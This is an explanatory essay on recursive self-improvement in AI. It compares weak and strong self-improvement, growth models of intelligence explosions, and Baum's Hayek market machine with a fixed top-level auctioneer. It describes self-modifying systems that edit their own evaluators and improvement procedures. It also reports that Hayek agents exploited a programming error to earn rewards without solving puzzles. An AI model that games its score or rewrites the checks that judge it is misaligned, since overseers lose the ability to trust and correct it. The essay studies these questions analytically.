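# Strong and weak self-improvement in AI, and whether a fixed top level limits capability growth

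## The parts of a self-improving system

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps change itself, keeps the changes, and then uses the changed version both for its ordinary work and for the next round of changes. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it in roughly this way. The idea is attractive, in that paper and in most of the literature, because one improvement may make the next one easier to find. People have argued since the mid-20th century about how far such a process could go. One question about architecture, discussed on a mailing list in 2006, is whether a part of the system that never changes would hold back everything else.

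A hypothetical parcel firm has a program that plans its delivery routes. One module estimates travel times, another assigns parcels to vans, and another puts the stops in order. At night, the program repeatedly tries to improve itself. It picks a module, has a language model write a new version, runs the planner with that version on 200 stored delivery days, and adds up the driving hours. If the total falls, the new version replaces the old one. If it doesn't, the program discards the new version and records it in a log of failed attempts.

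| Name | Meaning | In the route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Improver | The part of the process that makes the improvements | The nightly loop of writing, testing and keeping |
| Content base | What the improver works on and adds to | The modules and the log |
| Underlying machinery | The learning algorithms, code and hardware on which everything else runs | The language model, the programming language, the servers |
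| Lower layers | The modules whose proposals or results the top level chooses among | The modules for travel times, vans and stops |
| Top level | The part that has the last word over the rest | The goal, the selection rule or the improvement procedure |
| Goal | What the system should achieve | Parcels delivered on time at low cost |
| Score | The signal by which the top level judges success | Driving hours over the 200 stored days |
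| Selection rule | The rule for which modules or changes to keep | Keep the new version if the total is lower |
| Improvement procedure | The process that proposes changes | Picking a module and asking the language model for a new one |

Some of these parts overlap. The module that orders the stops belongs to the content base, because the program works on it, and also to the lower layers, because the selection rule has final control over it. The improver includes both the improvement procedure and the selection rule. It can be outside the system, as when human programmers rewrite the planner by hand.

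The overlap between improver and content base causes most of the trouble. Suppose the program also has a module that reads the log and picks what to work on next. A better version of that module improves the nightly loop itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) based a distinction on this overlap in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. A process is weakly self-improving if a roughly constant improver works on a growing content base, and strongly self-improving if the gains also make the improver more intelligent.

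The underlying machinery also needs a boundary, which in current systems usually runs between a trained model and what engineers have built around it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a self-improving system as a pair, S = (W, C), where W is the model's frozen parameters (the numbers it acquired in training) and C is the code that the system can change, such as prompts, tools, checkers and the program that coordinates them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "harness" to mean much the same as C and notes that the agent itself can edit it. The route planner changes only C, but *Audit the Scaffold* warns that frozen parameters are not enough to show that what the planner can ever do is fixed.

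### What "top level" can mean

"Top level" is the most ambiguous of these terms because the part that ultimately controls the system can be the goal, the selection rule or the improvement procedure. Any one of them can stay fixed while the other two change.

The firm's goal is to deliver parcels on time at low cost, and the program cannot change that goal. But driving hours may be a poor measure of it, since a plan that skips the remote villages scores very well. The program could then write a new score that counts late and missing parcels. It could also change how it writes modules and its rule for keeping them, while still serving the same goal. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards, has a similar split. Bill Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* describes it as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them.

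A frozen selection rule can still work when the goal changes. If the firm decides next year to save fuel instead of hours, it can keep the rule "Compare two totals and keep the version with the lower one", and somebody only has to supply different totals. The rule also works if the program finds an entirely new way of writing modules, because it doesn't depend on where a module came from. In 2006 Eric Baum, an AI researcher and the author of *What is Thought?*, illustrated this sort of top level with an auctioneer who knows only how to compare bids and choose the highest. Yudkowsky (2006) quotes the example in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*.

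The improvement procedure stays fixed if the program picks modules the same way and sends the same request to the same language model every night, even if the firm replaces the 200 test days with harder ones or has the program keep a collection of promising versions instead of one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental agent that modifies its own code, keeps such a collection. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that such systems may still generate and evaluate their changes by a fixed procedure. Another design, Hyperagents, makes the improvement procedure editable too.

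Researchers have recently started to distinguish the parts of a system that change from those that don't. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses the term "mutable scope" for everything a system may modify, from single outputs up to its evaluators and update procedures. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from recent experiments that one has to record which component changes and which evaluation stays fixed.

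Chen and colleagues make a coarser distinction. They call improvement against a fixed, outside evaluator "bounded self-refinement", and nearly all the papers in their survey are of this type. They reserve "open-ended" for systems that also modify the criteria or the machinery of improvement and have no fixed outside evaluator. A program that rewrites its own improvement procedure but faces the same outside test every night doesn't fit clearly into either category, though it is one of the most interesting cases for the question of a fixed top level. Their scheme also takes the goal as given, so it doesn't cover a system whose goal changes.

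Some systems may have no real top level. In 2006, Yudkowsky doubted that the term was very useful for evolved designs such as the human brain. He wrote that the brain has more than one centre of gravity: the limbic system, an ancient goal system around which everything else evolved; the prefrontal cortex, which handles reflection and the self-model; and the cerebellum, which in his account learns the real-time skill of thinking. Designed programs are probably an easier case, because their programmers can often identify the line of code that determines the final decision. Even then, calling the top level "fixed" conveys very little without specifying which part is meant.

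### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015) gave separate names to the case where a system changes itself without getting better and the case where it gets better without improving its ability to improve.

*Self-modification* changes a system's code but not its underlying algorithm. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves in this way to evade detection software. The route planner would be self-modifying if it renamed its own variables.

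*Self-improvement*, which Yampolskiy also calls weak self-improvement, raises performance but is unlikely to turn the algorithm into a fundamentally more capable one. His standard case is the genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions and keeps those that do best on a well-understood measure. He expects the gains to dry up quickly once the easy ones are gone. A program that speeds up other programs, if someone applied it to its own source code, might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and after a few more passes nothing at all. (The figures are his illustration, and he reports no measurement behind them.)

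*Recursive self-improvement*, or strong self-improvement, requires each version of a system to be better than the original at optimizing later versions. The process could replace the whole algorithm with a different approach several times. Extra hardware doesn't qualify by itself. A system that buys more of the same memory is no better at improving itself, but one that engineers a faster type of memory would meet the definition.

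Yampolskiy's sense of "weak" is similar to Yudkowsky's, but not the same. Yudkowsky's examples of weakly self-improving processes are the evolution of the human line and the growth of human culture, and in 2002 he thought both had accelerated. Yampolskiy's weak systems run into diminishing returns. Reading one author's "weak" in the other's sense therefore adds a forecast about growth. From here on, "weak" and "strong" have Yudkowsky's sense.

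Sources also disagree about how strictly to define recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which restates his levels, finds that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* sets a lower standard, requiring only that a change the system keeps must alter how the next improvement comes about. That standard seems rather generous, since the route planner would meet it just by installing a better log-reading module.

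Matt Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, used a stricter definition. He excluded genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and are selected by an outside measure they did not choose. A slightly stricter definition than his would make it true by definition that a system with a fixed selection rule cannot improve itself recursively. It would not settle how capable such a system could become, which seems the more useful question.

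Even if a system can replace most of its code, Yampolskiy raises as an open problem whether certain parts, such as the encoded goals or the module that verifies changes, must stay the same from one version to the next. He compares these parts to the stretches of DNA that many related species share almost unaltered. His main concern is that later versions should still be working on the original problem. He also cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis on a difficulty with changing the top-level structures. No higher module judges them, so a system that changes them has a hard time telling whether the change was good.

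### From Good to the exchange of 2006

This debate began with the British statistician Irving John Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's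 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes this condition in full.

This argument treats the machine as a single unit and leaves open which of its parts reappear in the machine it designs, and whether any have to.

Yudkowsky was using the term "seed AI" for such a machine by 1998. His reply to Robin Hanson, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), described humans as "A" optimized by "B" (evolution), whereas a seed AI would be "C" optimized by "C". He thought this difference would remain even if humans took control of their own genetics.

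Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter, written for a volume that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing, defines a seed AI more fully as one designed from the start to understand its own workings, alter them, and improve itself recursively. A seed AI needs some general intelligence before it can work on itself, and Yudkowsky expected the human programmers to do nearly all the improving in the early stages.

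In the same year, Yudkowsky and Goertzel had a short exchange on SL4, a mailing list about the prospects of advanced AI. Goertzel had distinguished self-modification as the human brain does it, where the low-level learning algorithms stay fixed and the brain learns higher-level ones on top of them, from more drastic kinds, in which a brain could add new neurotransmitters or rebuild itself molecule by molecule. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, posted on 27 February, Yudkowsky (2002) matched the human case to weak self-improvement and the drastic kinds to strong. He therefore distinguished weak from strong by whether a system changes the underlying machinery at its lowest level.

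In July 2006, Baum told Yudkowsky on SL4 that he saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. He suggested that a system could keep a simple top level fixed and become just as intelligent by adding more powerful layers beneath it. Yudkowsky replied on 14 July that the argument over top levels had little to do with recursive self-improvement, because an agent can use its entire intelligence to improve itself, wherever in the system most of the processing happens. He then returned to the underlying machinery and to how much humans lose by being unable to speed up their own neurons. His answer was mostly about the lower levels, so it did not fully test whether a top level that never changes limits how capable the whole system can become.

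## Weak and strong self-improvement, and how fast each can grow

Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter, which Baum was disputing, distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement by what improves. In weak self-improvement, the positive feedback happens only within the content base, and the improver, which is outside it, stays about as intelligent as before. In strong self-improvement, the gains directly make the improver more intelligent.

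Yudkowsky gives two examples of weak self-improvement. In the evolution of the human line, natural selection was the improver and hominid genes were the content base. Adaptations for intelligence and language made further designs possible and increased the selection pressure for more of both, but natural selection itself did not improve. In human culture, the brain is the improver and knowledge is the content base. New knowledge makes it easier to acquire more, and by his account all of this cultural growth happened with essentially the same brains.

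By 2006, Yudkowsky still defended the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, but he had become less sure of the history. He described the growth of culture as "accelerating" and no longer as "exponential", and he saw no evidence that hominid evolution had sped up as it approached the threshold it crossed. He had also earlier written that a seed AI is a strongly self-improving process, but now wrote only that it should be possible to build some minds that are.

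The chapter also describes how strong self-improvement would start. When an AI rewrites one of its own parts, it becomes a partial cause of that part, alongside the programmers. If the AI later gets more intelligent, it may be able to improve the part again. Yudkowsky calls this "self-encapsulation". The route planner, for example, might write a better log-reading module, get better at choosing what to work on, and then improve the module again. This second round doesn't have to lead to a third. If the AI has rewritten only a few small parts, the second round will also be small compared with what the programmers do.

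He expected the feedback to matter little for a long time. At first, an AI would resemble an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and is finished once it has applied its fixed set of routines everywhere. Later it might search for improvements, but need exponentially more computing power for steady gains. After that it might always be able to find many small improvements, but still need its programmers to make new kinds possible. The last stage he lists is the first in which its own changes sometimes make it smart enough to see improvements that it couldn't see before. He compares this to a ladder, where the question is whether the AI can see enough from one rung to reach the next.

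Suppose each improvement allows further improvements worth *m* times its own value. If *m* is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − *m*) times the first gain, which is twice as much for *m* = 0.5 and ten times as much for *m* = 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the total gain has no limit. A system with *m* = 0.5 fits the definition of strong self-improvement, but its total gain levels off at twice the first gain.

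Yudkowsky therefore added a caution to the definition, though later discussions of "explosions" often omit it. A strongly self-improving AI starts with a very weak improver, so its early growth may be slower than exponential. As the improver gets better, growth may become faster than exponential. Analogies with human culture can't establish a minimum early rate or a maximum later one, because culture had a powerful improver from the start.

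### A worked model

Let *C* be the size of the content base and *I* the intelligence of the improver. A simple model of the weak case is

dC/dt = I·C, with *I* constant.

The left side is the speed at which the content base grows. Because *C* also appears on the right, each gain makes the next one easier, and the result is exponential growth. A simple model of the strong case is

dI/dt = k·I^p.

Here the gains go directly to the improver, so *C* drops out. The constant *k* scales the speed of improvement, and the exponent *p* determines how much that speed changes as the improver becomes more intelligent. With *p* = 1, doubling its intelligence doubles the speed, and with *p* = 2 it quadruples the speed. If *p* is negative, each gain makes the next one slower.

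The table starts every process at 1, with *k* = 0.1 in the strong cases and *I* = 0.1 in the weak one.

| Process | Value at time *t* | After 10 units | After 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | e^(0.1t) | 2.72 | 22,026 |
| Strong, *p* = −1 | √(1 + 0.2t) | 1.73 | 4.58 |
| Strong, *p* = 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 2.25 | 36 |
| Strong, *p* = 1 | e^(0.1t) | 2.72 | 22,026 |
| Strong, *p* = 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | Infinite | No value |

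These processes illustrate both halves of Yudkowsky's caution. "Strong" describes where the gains go, and how fast the process grows depends on *p*. The strong process with *p* = 0.5 falls behind the weak one and never catches up, while the one with *p* = 2 reaches 10 after nine units of time and goes to infinity at the tenth. With *p* = 1, the strong process has the same curve as the weak one, so the curve alone doesn't show which process produced it.

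Little is known about *p* for AI research. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual way to derive it from the economics of research. Progress depends on research labour raised to a power λ, which allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and on a term β for ideas getting harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, research labour grows in proportion to AI efficiency, and *p* equals 1 + λ − β.

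For illustration only, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which they take from a working paper by Alan Chan and others. These values give *p* = 1.39, well above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. But Ord's version of the economic model caps λ at 1, and with the same β that would give at most 0.99, slightly slower than exponential. This comparison is rough because it mixes numbers from two models. Still, Li and colleagues also quote an estimate of λ/β with a 90% credible interval from 0.727 to 2.094, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

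These models also measure the efficiency of AI, not its intelligence. Ord points out that they describe a "labour explosion", in which the same hardware does the work of more and more researchers. A larger number of equally clever researchers may not count as a more intelligent improver in Yudkowsky's sense.

Baum expected slow progress because he thought that writing the software of intelligence was NP-hard, which puts it in a class of problems for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Yudkowsky replied that improvements on such problems don't add up, because a change to one part breaks another. He argued that if intelligence were like that, equal steps in hominid intelligence would have taken exponentially more generations each time, and they didn't. He allowed that evolution may have been working among poor designs, where large improvements were still common, and that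 the problem could get hard as designs improved. In the model, *p* would then be high at first and fall later. He thought an AI would still make an enormous leap before reaching that point, which seems plausible but doesn't follow from the hominid record.

### Why infinity needs ever shorter loops

In the strong model, capability reaches infinity at a finite date for any *p* above 1. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, and he takes it as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then. He also found that the equation makes infinity look easier to reach than it is, because it treats every gain as speeding up the improver immediately.

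In practice, a person or program has to find each improvement, build it in, train or test the new system, and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this loop takes the *generation time*. If the process with *p* = 2 from the table updates only once per time unit, each new value is the old one plus a tenth of its square. After ten loops the value is 6.1, whereas with continuous updating it would be infinite. After fifteen it is about 16,000. This growth is far faster than exponential, but the value remains finite at every later date.

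By Ord's theorem, capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the lengths of successive self-improvement loops add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The loops therefore have to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep their total length finite. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

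Large gains per loop can't produce a singularity if the loops shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the loops shorten as 1/n and each multiplies capability *A* by 2^A, but there is no singularity. In another, the loops shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and a singularity occurs even though each loop adds only 1/n to capability.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, a gain in capability helps research only after a fixed deployment delay, and any delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time. Capability still grows extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the illustrative values above, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a hundredfold gain over the starting level becomes a ten-thousandfold gain after 6.4 months and a hundred-millionfold gain after another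 6.4. Their proof doesn't cover systems that also have some feedback without a delay.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the loops could keep shortening toward zero. Some loops in AI development take decades, such as designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. Improving pretraining takes months. An agent can redesign the software around its model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that loop to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Once the loops can't get any shorter, a process that improves by a constant factor per loop grows exponentially. Ord therefore sketches four stages: exponential growth at human speed, faster-than-exponential growth while the loops shorten, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

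A strongly self-improving process could therefore follow the kind of curve expected from a weak one for much of its duration. Progress could still be fast during that time. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-only progress each year.

Weak and strong self-improvement are also hard to distinguish from outside. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is faster than exponential, but Ord shows that it need not lead to a singularity. He also shows that returns over a finite period cannot confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions. The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

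Li and colleagues calculated how much data even an ideal observer would need to distinguish steady exponential growth from accelerating growth with a 5% chance of error. This observer knows the starting pace of improvement and exactly how fast that pace would rise if growth were accelerating, but would still need to see 130 improvements of 1% each, or nine doublings. Observing the 1% improvements would take about 6.6 months on average, leaving ten months before the explosion in their model. Observing the doublings would take 17.3 months and leave 1.7 months. These times depend on the model's illustrative settings. The test only distinguishes steady growth from accelerating growth, so it would classify a strong process with *p* = 1 as steady.

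### Bonds, compilers and chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (December 2008), Yudkowsky restated the idea with an example about money. A man earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. A friend persuades him to invest in a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500 too. His income has risen once and won't rise again. If he instead owned $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would compound at 4% a year and reach about $148,000 after ten years.

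Yudkowsky compares a self-optimizing compiler to the man with a single bond. The compiler is much like the program in Yampolskiy's example that speeds up its own source code. It runs faster after optimizing itself but has no new optimizations to apply, so the gain comes only once. Yudkowsky calls feedback recursive only if it is repeatable.

Yudkowsky proposes testing for a genuine loop by adding something from outside and seeing whether the rate of growth changes. An unexpected $10,000 would make no long-term difference to a man who buys $100 of bonds every year regardless, but a man who invests half of whatever he finds would earn more from then on. According to Yudkowsky, someone who invests 0.1% of all his earnings also has a genuine loop, but it is so weak that any stronger loop would outgrow it.

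Yudkowsky applied the same test to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, which he put at every eighteen months. Chip engineers use computers, so better chips could help them design the next ones faster. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time to seventeen months, and that restricting them to computers from ten years in the past would lengthen it to nineteen. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together and pay somewhat more, though neither of them had figures from Intel.

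The result changes if the engineers themselves are software running on the chips they design. The first doubling in speed takes eighteen months, the next takes nine because the engineers now think twice as fast, and speed reaches infinity after three years. Ray Solomonoff had published a model of this kind in 1985, and it meets Ord's condition because each loop takes half as long as the last. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and not even very interesting, since it makes researchers faster without making them smarter. As an example, he wrote that a chimpanzee can't do in 100 years what a human does in 95.

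The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that "recursive" could mean two things. It could mean accelerating growth, in which case one has to show that a given AI would accelerate. It could also mean a loop of factors that each encourage the next, but such loops don't always accelerate. Yudkowsky accepted that most AIs with such a loop would not take off. The model with *p* = 0.5 is an example.

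The falling-money test also has a limitation that the comments don't mention. It detects sustained feedback, but not whether the feedback reaches the improver. The reinvested bonds grow by the equation dy/dt = 0.04·y, which has the same form as the *weak* model. By this test, human culture has a strong feedback loop, because if a society with constant brains were given a library of new knowledge, its output of knowledge would rise and stay higher. To check whether feedback reaches the improver, one would have to take the improver after many rounds of gains, give it back the original content base, and see whether it now improves that content faster than it did the first time. The route planner, for example, would have to start again from its old modules, keeping only its upgraded nightly loop.

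### The dispute over human culture

How humanity would do on that test depends on what the improver keeps and what is reset to its starting state. Much of the argument about culture is about this distinction.

In 2008, several readers of Yudkowsky's essays argued that humanity was already improving its own improver. Tim Tyler, whom *Sustained Strong Recursion* names as an opponent, agreed that the genetics of the brain had hardly changed, but he argued that education through culture and augmentation by machines had repeatedly improved human intelligence, with the gains accumulating. Critics also cited sexual selection, since human ancestors used their brains to choose mates and so influenced the brains of the next generation. Another reader replied that someone choosing among the available mates can nudge evolution but can't design a better mate, and may choose the funny one over the clever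 one.

The sexual selection argument seems right. Evolution shaped brains, and brains in turn influenced selection through the choice of mates. This feedback loop was real, but on the scale of Yudkowsky's investor it was nearer to 0.1% than to 80%.

Baum had made the more detailed case two years earlier. He thought that language explains the gap between humans and apes, because it let people pass on programs for thinking and improve them over many lifetimes. One of his examples was theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. He suspected that it is a complex program that people extended by thinking about the problem and handed down in bedtime stories and fiction. He also cited recursion and the axiomatic method, which derives results from a few stated assumptions. People discovered these and learn them from each other, and Baum thought they improve intelligence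 "in a core way". If he was right, some of the content of culture has made the people who improve it more intelligent.

Yudkowsky agreed with much of this. He thought it plausible that much human mental software is cultural, since evolution can add only about one bit of information to the genome per generation, and he wrote that a human raised in isolation may not be much more than a chimpanzee. But he didn't conclude that the software comes mainly from outside. A child raised in total darkness would end up blind because the visual cortex evolved to rely on light to develop properly, not because light contains the program for vision.

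His main reply was that people who teach each other how to think are pulling levers on an enormously complex machine they didn't build. Telling a person to try to falsify theories instead of proving them may teach them something important, but carving the same words on a rock does nothing. Early AI researchers wrote down what they knew about being a scientist, but this didn't produce an artificial scientist because they had described the levers without seeing the machine. Kanzi, a bonobo, picked up some interesting parts of human language and culture, but not enough to go to college.

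He then turned to the brain's hardware, which culture has not changed. Neurons fire at about 200 Hz, and people cannot by thinking make them run at 200 MHz, do arithmetic without noise, or give themselves a hundred times as much brain. He called this a "cheap shot", but a valid one. Evolution also produced the brain's built-in software, so he expected equally large improvements to be possible there. In his view, changes at deeper levels bring more power.

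This reply shows that culture hasn't changed the machinery of the brain, and how much a mind might gain if it could change its own. But the definition of a weak process requires the improver's intelligence to stay roughly constant, and the reply doesn't show that it has done so under culture. A mathematician who knows algebra and the axiomatic method will get further with the same facts than an equally gifted one from 10,000 years ago. The improver has improved a lot if we count it as the person with all her methods, but hardly at all if we count only the brain she was born with.

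Yudkowsky had drawn the line between weak and strong self-improvement in two places. In his February 2002 reply to Goertzel, he counted self-improvement as strong only if it changed the underlying machinery, which the human brain cannot do. By that standard, learning a better way to learn is still weak. By the definition in the chapter, it should be strong if it makes the learner more intelligent. Baum's examples are cases where the two standards give different results.

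### Kind or degree

The worked model can be adjusted to cover the cases in between. Let the intelligence of the improver depend on the content base, as I = 0.1·C^q. If *q* is zero, the gains never reach the improver and the process is weak. If *q* is above zero, they do reach it and the process is strong. With *C* = 1 at the start:

| *q* | *C* after 10 units | *C* becomes infinite at |
|---|---|---|
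| 0 | 2.72 | Never |
| 0.01 | 2.73 | 1,000 units |
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 100 units |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 20 units |
| 1 | Infinite | 10 units |

Mathematically, the top row differs in kind from all the others because only it stays finite for ever. Even this depends on the formula. If the improver's intelligence rises only with the logarithm of the content base, the process is strong and grows faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord identified this intermediate case. If each loop has a minimum length, none of the rows reaches infinity. They then differ only in how quickly they diverge, and the gap between *q* = 0 and *q* = 0.01 is about half a percent after ten units.

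The distinction between weak and strong self-improvement is sharply defined, though its effects are gradual. Once someone has specified what belongs to the improver, the gains either reach it or they don't, so Baum was wrong to see no distinction. But he seems right that human culture isn't a clear case of weak self-improvement, unless the improver means only the brain's built-in machinery. Yudkowsky's description of culture is better read as a claim about how deep the changes go, which is that people can change their methods but not the machinery that runs them.

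Depth and strength of feedback can vary independently. A self-optimizing compiler changes its own machine code, which is about as deep as software goes, but it gains from this only once. People have built on the axiomatic method for more than two thousand years, though it changes nothing in the brain's design. Yudkowsky's rule that power increases with depth is convincing for raw speed, where chips are a million times faster than neurons. For the rest of intelligence, he offered it as "a good bet". Baum's further claim that better layers under a fixed top level could do just as well is a bet against a related idea.

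## The argument that a fixed top level is no handicap

In the message that Yudkowsky quotes in his 2006 reply, Baum suggests that the top level of an intelligent system may be, and to some extent may have to be, a module that contains almost no knowledge. It compares what the modules below it offer and keeps the best. It has no information about what it is comparing or how a module arrived at its offer, so programmers can write it once and leave it alone. The intelligence is in the layers below. Baum concludes that even if there were some way to keep improving the top level, better layers beneath a fixed one could "presumably" achieve as much.

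Besides the auctioneer, he gave the example of a test module that tries alternative lower modules, receives a simple measure of how well each worked, and keeps the best ones. The route planner's nightly rule works this way.

Baum's argument depends mostly on the assumption behind the word "presumably", that a lower module can do any useful thinking that a smarter top level would have done. Suppose the parcel firm wants the top level to check the weather forecast before it chooses between two plans. In Baum's design, a lower module could read the forecast and add an hour to its estimate for the plan that uses the mountain road. The top level would then choose correctly by comparing two numbers, without any information about the weather. This works whenever the improvement affects the numbers that the top level compares, but otherwise a cleverer module has no advantage.

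### How the Hayek machine works

Baum had already built a system with an auctioneer at the top, the "Hayek machine", named after the economist Friedrich Hayek and introduced in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces the idea of rewarding modules for their contributions to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid for the right to post messages. Jürgen Schmidhuber then let the modules set their own bids and kept the total amount of credit constant, and Baum added strict property rights.

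*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) gives the fullest account of the machine. The machine's modules, called agents, are small computer programs, each with a sum of money. The machine works on a puzzle through a series of auctions. In each auction, every agent simulates what its program would do to the puzzle and estimates how much the resulting position is worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The auctioneer picks the highest bidder, which pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and then acts on the puzzle. The new winner keeps any reward from the puzzle and receives the winning bid in the next auction.

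Suppose three agents solve a puzzle with a reward of 10:

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 8 from the second agent | 3 |
| Second | 8 | 9 from the third agent | 1 |
| Third | 9 | 10 from the puzzle | 1 |

The first agent doesn't receive the reward, but it earns money because it left the puzzle in a position that another agent would pay 8 for. If it had left a worse position, the next bid might have been 2, and it would have lost 3. Credit therefore passes back from the reward to the early moves that made it possible, without any part of the system having to work out who deserves it. Competition also makes bids more accurate. A rival that can do the third agent's job could bid 9.5 and still make a profit, and the second agent would then earn more.

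An agent with more than ten times a fixed starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy that sum, and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. Every agent pays a tiny tax on the computing time it uses. If an agent's wealth drops below its starting capital, the machine deletes the agent and returns the remaining money to the agent's creator.

Baum and Durdanovic base these rules on the principles that everything belongs to some agent, that agents trade voluntarily, and that trades neither create nor destroy money. If the agents also accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the puzzle. The abstract of Baum's 1998 paper, quoted in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), compares an earlier version of this result to the First Theorem of Welfare Economics,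 which describes conditions under which competitive markets waste nothing. The theorem doesn't show that the machine will work, because the agents start as random code and are far from rational, but Baum hoped that irrational agents would go broke.

*Market-based Architectures* also mentions a later version that uses Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. There is a proof that this market produces a globally optimal policy if it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. A very simple chooser is therefore compatible with optimal behaviour, though the proof does not establish whether agents that start as random code would ever reach the equilibrium.

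### Copying stacks of blocks

Blocks World is an old test problem in AI. The version Baum and Durdanovic used has four stacks of coloured blocks. One is a template that the machine can look at but not touch. The other three contain blocks of the same colours, stacked at random, and the machine has to rebuild the template on one of them and then declare that it has finished. For a template of *n* blocks, it receives a reward of *n* if the copy is right and nothing otherwise. Because the machine has only three stacks to work with, reaching a buried block can take a long series of moves, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

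The machine began with one-block puzzles and received larger ones as it improved. A single hand-written program created the first agents from random instructions. After about a week on a 450 MHz Pentium, the best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block templates and three colours. Hundreds of agents acted one after another, and the only reward came at the end.

In this run, the agents' programming language included an instruction that counts how many blocks of the copy are already correct. Without it, the machine evolved an approximation of the count and solved puzzles of about 50 blocks. In other runs it found a way to compute the exact count, but this ran so slowly that after a week the machine had only reached puzzles of 20 blocks.

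Other learning methods did much worse. A neural network trained by trial and error could solve eight-block puzzles with the counting instruction and four-block puzzles without it, even though the experimenters told it when the copy was complete. Planning programs are a tougher comparison. One solved a 100-block stacking problem in 11 minutes, but it knew the goal in advance, and all its blocks started separately on the table.

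The agents evolved a division of labour that nobody had programmed. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy. About a thousand "stackers" each tried a different sequence of moves and bid more the more blocks it would leave correct, so the most successful one won the auction. When the copy was complete, a "closer" declared the puzzle finished. The auctioneer contributed no knowledge of blocks, colours or copying, as Baum's argument requires.

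The choice of simple rule at the top did matter. When Baum and Durdanovic gave each bidder a chance of winning in proportion to its bid, instead of always choosing the highest, the machine never solved puzzles of more than six blocks. If a programming error let agents make money without solving puzzles, they stopped cooperating and exploited the error. If the tax was too high, the population collapsed into more or less random code. The auctioneer contains very little knowledge, but the rules around it contain a good deal of economic knowledge, all supplied by the designers.

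### What held the machine back

On Rubik's cube, the machine always made progress for a few days and then stopped. In one set of runs it got about ten of the cube's small pieces into place, which is further than many people get. Baum and Durdanovic attribute the plateau to the search for new code, not to the auction. Each further step needed a longer section of code, until the next one was too long for the machine to find. The programming language was another obstacle, because in some versions the agents could not express the idea that several coloured squares belong to one physical piece.

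They also had some evidence that the programming language was a limit. They believed the language in their main experiments could not express every possible computation, and the populations that evolved in it could solve only puzzles up to a certain size. They report that Hayek4, a version with a more powerful language, evolved a general solution for Blocks World puzzles of any size. That fits Baum's view that improvements below the top can be enough, although the researchers replaced the language themselves. But Hayek4 got stuck on Rubik's cube.

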